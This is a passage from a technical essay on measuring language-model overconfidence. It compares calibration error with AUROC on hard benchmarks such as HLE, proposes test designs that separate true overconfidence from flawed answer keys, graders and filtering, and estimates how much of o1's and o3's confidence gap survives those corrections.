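When the researchers fitted HTC on any of the other five tests, its AUROC on HLE was lower, between 0.55 and 0.60. HTC could therefore rank HLE answers this well without being fitted on marked HLE answers, but its ECE was then never below 12.9 points. Its confidence level also failed to transfer in the other direction. When the researchers fitted HTC on HLE and applied it to a set of competition mathematics problems, its ECE was 75 points, presumably because it still gave most answers low confidence. Its AUROC there was 0.70.

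HTC does improve discrimination on some other tests. Its AUROC was 0.706 on GPQA, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence, and 0.752 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.655. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results with newer models on agent tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HTC discriminated worse than stated confidence on all three of the paper's main agent tests.

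Correcting a model's overall confidence level can leave discrimination unchanged at moderate accuracy too. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 was right on 296 of 554 attempts to place an object from a description. Rescaling its token confidence reduced overconfidence from 44 points to about zero. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, but chance could explain that difference.

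Discrimination can still improve when successes are rare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent for giving its successful steps higher confidence than its failures. On TextWorld, a set of text-based games, only 37 of 600 test steps succeeded. With this training, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.78 and ECE fell from 59 to 10 points. After training, 33% of the steps in the top tenth by confidence succeeded, compared with 6% of all steps. This improvement helps someone choose which steps to trust, but ECE alone couldn't have distinguished it from a change in the overall level of confidence.

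### Models that predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that overconfident models often distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They measured overconfidence and AUROC separately in three experiments on programming tasks.

The simplest experiment used 1,140 Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it, after a warning that failure would have serious consequences. Models with a reasoning mode had it switched off so they couldn't work out the solution before estimating. Every model overestimated its success rate, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

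In another experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each of the 512 runs had nine contracts, and models could see the results of their earlier attempts. The contracts mixed tasks that every model had solved with tasks that none had. On average, half were solvable, so a model that accepted all of them would break even.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 made more money as the runs went on because it learned to decline about half the contracts, even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. The overall level of a model's confidence therefore still matters for decisions. With an AUROC of 0.7 and the bell-curve assumption used above, accepting only the more confident half would earn about 14 cents per contract offered, but a model too confident to decline anything gets none of that benefit.

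The contracts also provide evidence on whether models act on their stated confidence, which is the weak point in Kalai and colleagues' proposal for confidence targets. Models mostly accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. These decisions were reasonable given the stated chances, but those chances were too high.

In the last experiment, ten models tried to repair real software in 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each one. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. But only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing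 than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped separate these from the tasks they would fail, but it then rose slowly on the failures too.

Asking for confidence after the work may help more on other kinds of question. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 on mathematics problems when it gave its confidence before solving them, and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. The gains were small for factual recall. These results show that a model can be overconfident and still discriminate between right and wrong answers. They don't show how well current models discriminate on an exam where they fail nearly every question, because none of these tasks had accuracy near zero.

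### AUROC on hard tests in 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured models' stated confidence on 4,520 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy was far above HLE levels, but the models still ranked differently on calibration than on discrimination.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 39.1 | 0.60–0.63 |
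| Qwen3.5-397B | 58 | 31.6 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 7.5 | 0.65–0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 15.9 | 0.73–0.77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the lowest calibration error, but Qwen3.5 was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, the four models had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.70.

The researchers also applied standard corrections that learn from answers already marked right or wrong. One reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's ECE on BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 15.9 points to 0.1, but also lowered the model's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.58. The correction had made many different confidences nearly equal, which removed differences that helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

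Other papers report similar trade-offs. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods and found that the best at discrimination were often not the best at calibration. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which derives confidence from the likelihood of factual statements, instruction-tuned models with a chat format had a lower ECE than base models without one (8.8 points against 14.0), but also a lower AUROC (0.65 against 0.74).

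Models appear to be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on easier exams. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Both are well above GPT-4.1's 0.61 on HLE, although the models are different as well as the questions. The link with difficulty is weaker within GPT-4.1's own results. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 12 points on SimpleQA, 45 on GPQA and 66 on HLE, with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.61 respectively. From GPQA to HLE, its calibration error rose by about 20 points, with no sign that it had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

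Zhang, Zhu and colleagues improved discrimination by giving models a record of their past results. Their method finds 50 similar past questions on which the model stated similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. The model then reads some of those cases and revises its confidence. The final confidence is the average of this revised figure and the model's accuracy on the 50 questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.91. But at 3% accuracy, 50 past questions would contain only one or two right answers on average, so the record would be much less useful for deciding which new answers to trust.

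## Design a test that separates overconfidence from measurement faults

Several of the checks so far can't be completed because the data needed for a comparison is missing. For instance, HLE's published results don't show how o1 did on the questions that the filter rejected, or whether its confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A purpose-built test could collect this data from the start.

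### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 90% on a hard exam and a measured accuracy of 3%. The model may be overconfident by the full 87 points, but other causes could produce part of the gap. Each cause would have effects that researchers can check for.

| Explanation of the gap | What it predicts | Comparison | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
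| Wrong answer keys | Correcting the keys removes much of the gap | The same answers, marked with the old and the audited keys | The gap hardly changes |
| Grader mistakes | People accept many answers that the grader rejected | Grader and human marks on the same sample | People agree with the grader |
| The way of asking | The gap depends on the method | Several methods on the same questions | Every method gives a large gap |
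| Filtering | The gap is much smaller on unfiltered questions | Filtered and unfiltered sets from one pool | The gap is about as large on both |
| Bad luck on one attempt | New attempts succeed about as often as the model stated | Repeated answers to each question | Success stays far below confidence |
| A habit of writing high numbers | Confidence barely moves with difficulty | Easy to hard questions from one source | Confidence falls along with accuracy |
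| Inability to state low odds | Confidence is too high even when the odds are obvious | Items with a known chance of success | The model states the known chance |

The last two rows are more about what kind of overconfidence a model has than whether it is overconfident. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer needs a different remedy from one that misjudges a particular type of question.

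It is best to run all the comparisons on one set of questions, because the faults interact. For example, if filtered and unfiltered questions were compared without auditing the answer keys, some of the damage done by bad keys would look like an effect of the filter.

### Keep an unfiltered set beside the filtered one

Suppose experts write 3,000 questions without seeing how any model answers them. The organisers set aside a random 1,000 as the unfiltered set and run the filter on the other 2,000. If about 19% pass, as on HLE, the filtered set has about 370 questions. Both sets then have the same authors and rules, and differ only in the filter.

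The difference between a model's confidence gaps on the two sets shows how much the filter added to the gap. The team should include some models that were not used in the filtering.

At 3% accuracy, 370 questions would give only about 11 right answers. That many questions is enough to measure accuracy to within about two points, but measuring AUROC takes around 70 right answers. A team that wants both measurements has to write many more questions or measure discrimination mainly on the unfiltered set.

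The audit of the answer key should cover a random sample from each set, and the experts should solve the questions without seeing any model's answer. A small sample gives an imprecise disagreement rate. Phan and colleagues based their 15.4% rate for HLE on a final audit of 200 questions, which leaves a margin of about five points either way.

To check the grader, people can review every answer it accepted and a random sample of those it rejected. The team should also set its rule for what counts as correct before it sees any results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a different rule can substantially change which confidence methods perform best.

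### Ask in several ways, several times

Useful methods would include HLE's own prompt, a prompt that defines the scale, agreement among repeated samples, and a request that presents the model's answer as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open models gave identical answers 16 to 27 points more confidence on average, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as their own. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for one Llama model to 35 for one Qwen model, so no single correction would suit every model.

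Repeating a task shows whether a mistake is persistent or due to chance. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models on command-line tasks, asks each model five times to estimate its chance of success before it tries a task. It then compares the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at that task.

That success rate is the right comparison only if the prompt asks for the model's chance of solving the question. A model that answers correctly on three attempts out of ten should then write 30% every time. If the prompt instead asks about the answer just given, a model that can recognise its mistakes should write a low percentage beside each wrong answer and a high one beside each right answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first case capability calibration and the second response calibration. HLE's prompt asks about the answer just given,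 so each percentage should be compared with the mark for that answer.

A few repeated attempts also leave the model's chance of success on an individual question uncertain. If it fails all five attempts, that chance could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The limit falls to 26% after ten failures and to 3% after about 100. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) concludes more generally that repeated failures can't rule out a small chance of success. This uncertainty hardly affects the average confidence gap, because five attempts at each of 400 questions already give 2,000 marks.

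Those 2,000 marks are not independent, though. The same paper cites a finding from programming tests that an interval calculated as if the marks were independent is about twice as wide as it should be for the questions on the test, and about half as wide as it should be for new questions. *Blind Spots* accounts for this by resampling whole tasks.

### Vary the difficulty and include known odds

Comparing HLE with an easy mathematics test changes the subject and style of the questions as well as their difficulty. *GRACE* (2025) avoids this by revealing each question one clue at a time, so the same question gets easier. Teams of people also answered the questions and could interrupt as soon as they felt sure enough. More clues raised people's confidence but apparently not the models'. Exam writers could similarly add hints to a hard question until most models solve it.

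LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, varied difficulty and had known odds. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends known odds to written cases. It simulates three settings, including companies that may default on their debts. Hidden factors fully determine whether a company defaults, but the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. Averaging over everything the memo leaves out gives the exact probability of default, which is 12.3% for one healthcare company.

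If that company doesn't default, an ordinary test gives the best score to a model that said 0%. Dai and colleagues instead compare the model's probability $q$ with the exact one, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. For the healthcare company, a prediction of 10% scores 0.003 and one of 50% scores 0.32. Averaging the divergence over many memos also detects a failure that calibration error misses. A model that predicts the overall default rate for every company is well calibrated, but its divergence is still positive wherever the memos carry information.

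These memos test how well a model estimates the chance of an event, which may be a different skill from judging its own answer. A simpler item is closer to a very hard exam. A program draws one of 33 numbers at random, and the model has to guess which. The model's chance of guessing correctly is 3% whatever it knows, no expert can dispute the answer key, and nobody has filtered the questions.

If the model states 90% here, it has a problem with stating probabilities at all. If it states 3%, it can write low numbers, so its 90% on exam questions must come from misjudging the questions. Passing this test wouldn't show that it recognises difficulty in general, since the number is obviously a guess.

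### ConfidenceBench as a partial model

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used several of these ideas. Their test, published in July, has 50 multiple-choice questions of each of four types:

- **Spatial reasoning:** where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- **High-precision mathematics:** calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
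- **Word lookup:** the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book, for example.
- **Unknowable:** facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The prompt defines the confidence scale, with 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a random guess among the four options. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. When a response had no usable answer, the researchers entered a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, so entering 100% instead, as HLE does, would have raised its mean confidence by 14 points.

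The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline, which describes a guesser with 25% accuracy. The models were right more than half the time, so a fairer reference for each is a forecast that always states the model's own overall accuracy.

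| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the reference, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better than it.

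The 0.1875 baseline would be too lenient on a very hard exam. A model with 3% accuracy that gave 40% confidence for every answer would score 0.166 and pass, despite being overconfident by 37 percentage points.

The unknowable questions don't quite have known odds. Strong models usually stated 25% but were right far more often, most likely because some options were easier to rule out than the author expected. For example, few kiosks are purple. This makes the models look underconfident, though 25% may have been a sensible estimate for a choice that seemed random. Using a random draw to decide which option is correct would fix the odds at exactly 25%.

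The human comparison uses one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, against 0.103 for the two best models. That 0.002 difference is smaller than the variation between one model's runs, and we can't tell from one person how much people differ. The volunteer scored 28% on the unknowable questions, but with 50 questions the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

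The test also provides little evidence about accuracy near zero, because the weakest model got 55% right and guessing alone gives 25%. At 3% accuracy, 200 questions would yield six right answers. Even at the actual accuracies, the test is small for comparing good models. A perfectly calibrated model with its confidence spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 7 points by chance, close to the leading models' 7 to 9 points. The first author wrote all the questions and keeps them private, so outsiders can't audit the answer keys.

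### What a report should publish

Privacy needn't prevent a full report, because confidences and marks are useful without the text of the questions. At a minimum, a report on calibration should include:

- the confidence and grade for every answer, under a question number, with missing confidences left blank;
- mean stated confidence and accuracy;
- a calibration curve, with an interval and the number of answers for each bin;
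- AUROC, with an interval and the number of right answers;
- the code, including the prompts and the rule for forming bins.

Readers can calculate everything else on the list from the individual confidences and grades. Scale Labs reports accuracy and RMS calibration error for HLE, but readers can't calculate mean confidence exactly from those two numbers. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes a table of individual HLE grades for 19 models and 1,792 questions, with about 39% of its cells filled. The table records whether each answer was right or wrong but not the model's confidence, so it can't be used to check calibration.

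Han and colleagues used the common formula $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for their error bars, which gives a width of zero when a bin's accuracy $p$ is zero. A Wilson interval avoids this problem, running from zero to 8.8% for a bin with no right answers out of 40.

The code should pass a test on invented data before anyone trusts its output. If 2,500 answers all have 90% confidence and none are right, the calibration error should be 90 percentage points, and a result of 88 would reveal a missing bin. Dai and colleagues ran a more thorough check. They fed their simulations' exact probabilities into a measure of calibration across subgroups, and the measured error was still positive because the measure counts chance variation as miscalibration.

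Khaitan and colleagues' study of open conjectures comes closest to covering the whole list. It reports the model's confidence in each conjecture, the mean confidence, a success rate with a Wilson interval (5.5 to 18.5%), results by confidence band, the Brier score and AUROC. The proof checker Lean verified the solutions, so there was no answer key that could contain errors. However, Lean checks only the formal statement, and some of the proofs assume geometric facts.

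The study also gives its results before and after each correction to the list.

| Problems counted | Solved | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 13 | 49.4 | 0.709 |
| The 92 still open when the model gave its confidences | 11 | 49.5 | 0.660 |
| The same 92, without credit for two loophole answers | 9 | 51.7 | 0.718 |
| The 87 with a clear and faithful statement | 9 | 51.3 | 0.714 |

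The two loophole answers solved the problems as written, but not as mathematicians had intended them. Changing the marks for those two answers moved the ECE by about two points and the AUROC by 0.06. With nine successes, the AUROC of 0.714 has a standard error of about 0.10, so its 95% range is roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The model is clearly overconfident, but its ability to rank problems is only just distinguishable from chance.

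### o1: how much of the gap survives

o1's gap on HLE was 85 points (93% mean confidence and 8.0% accuracy). This subtraction involves no bins, so the probable coding fault doesn't affect it.

A generous allowance for wrong answer keys is 30 points. This is the FutureHouse estimate that The Decoder reported, rounded up and applied to the whole exam, with every affected o1 answer counted as correct. The higher estimates cover only physics or count every unresolved question as faulty. Subtracting the allowance leaves a gap of at least 55 points.

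The other measurable faults account for less of o1's measured overconfidence. In the physics audit, experts blamed the grader for about 4% of failures on HLE. If the same were true of o1's failures, its accuracy would rise by another four points. If 5% of its responses had lacked a confidence and the grader had entered 100 for each, that would explain less than half a point. In the open models, stated percentages fell by 18 points on average when the answers were presented as a user's. Subtracting that as well would still leave o1 overconfident by about 33 points. The total is rough because these allowances come from other models and questions, but each probably errs in o1's favour, except perhaps the 18 points.

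Filtering doesn't allow a subtraction like this. A bad key changes the mark on one answer, so the share of bad keys limits the damage. The filter removed whole questions, and nobody outside the project knows how confident o1 was on them or how many it got right. If 19% of the questions passed, the gap on everything that contributors tried is

$$G_{\text{all}} = 0.19\,G_{\text{kept}} + 0.81\,G_{\text{rejected}}$$

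The table uses 55 points for the kept questions and assumes that o1 was also 93% confident on the rejected ones.

| o1's accuracy on the rejected questions | Gap on the rejected questions | Gap on all questions tried |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −7 | 5 |
| 80% | 13 | 21 |
| 50% | 43 | 45 |

All three rows fit the published results, so o1 could have been almost right about its average accuracy before filtering, or badly overconfident. Its results on a random sample of the rejected questions would narrow this down.

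The evidence supports the conclusion that o1 was overconfident on HLE by a wide margin, probably more than 50 points on HLE's own prompt. How overconfident it was on expert questions in general is unknown.

### o3: a lower error without better self-knowledge

o3's gap was about 35 points (55% mean confidence and 20.3% accuracy), so the same 30-point allowance for bad keys would leave only 5. For o3, bad keys alone could explain most of the gap, although it would have had to answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

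o3's calibration error of 34, against 83 for o1, might still suggest that its confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct. The table compares o3's own confidence with three replacements for the same answers. Han and colleagues measured the error for the random replacement, and the errors for the other two follow from the formula for RMS calibration error.

| Confidence attached to o3's answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
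|---|---|---|
| o3's own | 34 | Not published |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 36 | 0.5 |
| 55% on every answer | 35 | 0.5 |
| 100% on right answers and 43.5% on wrong ones | 39 | 1 |

o3's error is not significantly better than the random one, and it is almost the same as the error from writing 55% every time. The replacement in the last row has the same mean confidence and identifies every right answer, yet its error is the highest of the four. A fall from 83 to 34 therefore can't show that o3 had become better at recognising its mistakes.

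The flat calibration curve is evidence against better self-knowledge but doesn't rule it out, because wide error bars can hide a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. AUROC would be a sharper test. o3 got about 500 answers right, so a value above roughly 0.53 would be distinguishable from guessing. Anyone with the stored confidences and grades could calculate it in a few minutes.

There is other evidence that a model's average confidence can be stable but have little connection to its answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied six models that judged the ages of authors. Their mean confidences differed widely and reliably, but in five of the six, higher confidence was either unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers.

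### Whether the faults matter to users

Someone might object that this care is unnecessary, because people do ask models hard questions, and a wrong answer marked 90% misleads them whether or not a filter selected the question. The conjecture study supports this objection. Mathematicians already use models on open problems, and nobody picked those conjectures because models had failed them, yet the model was still overconfident by 51 points. The study's 50% cut-off did favour overestimates, but a mathematician who asks a model for promising problems would get a list with the same bias.

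The objection doesn't justify using a faulty answer key or grader. If a model gives the right answer with 95% confidence and the exam marks it wrong, no user is harmed.

HLE results are weaker evidence of overconfidence in ordinary use than they look, because HLE kept only questions that several leading models had failed, and people don't choose their questions that way. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and gets 5% of HLE-like questions right and 93% of all others. If 1% of a person's questions are HLE-like, the model is right 92% of the time and slightly underconfident. If 10% are, it is overconfident by 6 points, and if 50% are, by 41 points. Estimating the model's overconfidence for that person therefore requires knowing how often they ask HLE-like questions, which HLE doesn't measure.

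HLE's rules make its questions unusual in other ways. Contributors had to write original questions with one short, checkable answer. Reviewers rejected questions that a simple web search could answer, along with requests for proofs, explanations and opinions. Phan and colleagues describe the exam as a test of structured academic problems, not open-ended research.

The objection is strongest for specialists. A doctor or physicist may ask many questions near the edge of a model's knowledge. If the model reports 90% confidence on all of them, the specialist can't tell from its confidence which ones are too hard for it. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a random sample of the questions specialists ask and experts to mark the answers. Many of those questions would have no single right answer, so even that sample would cover only part of what people use models for.
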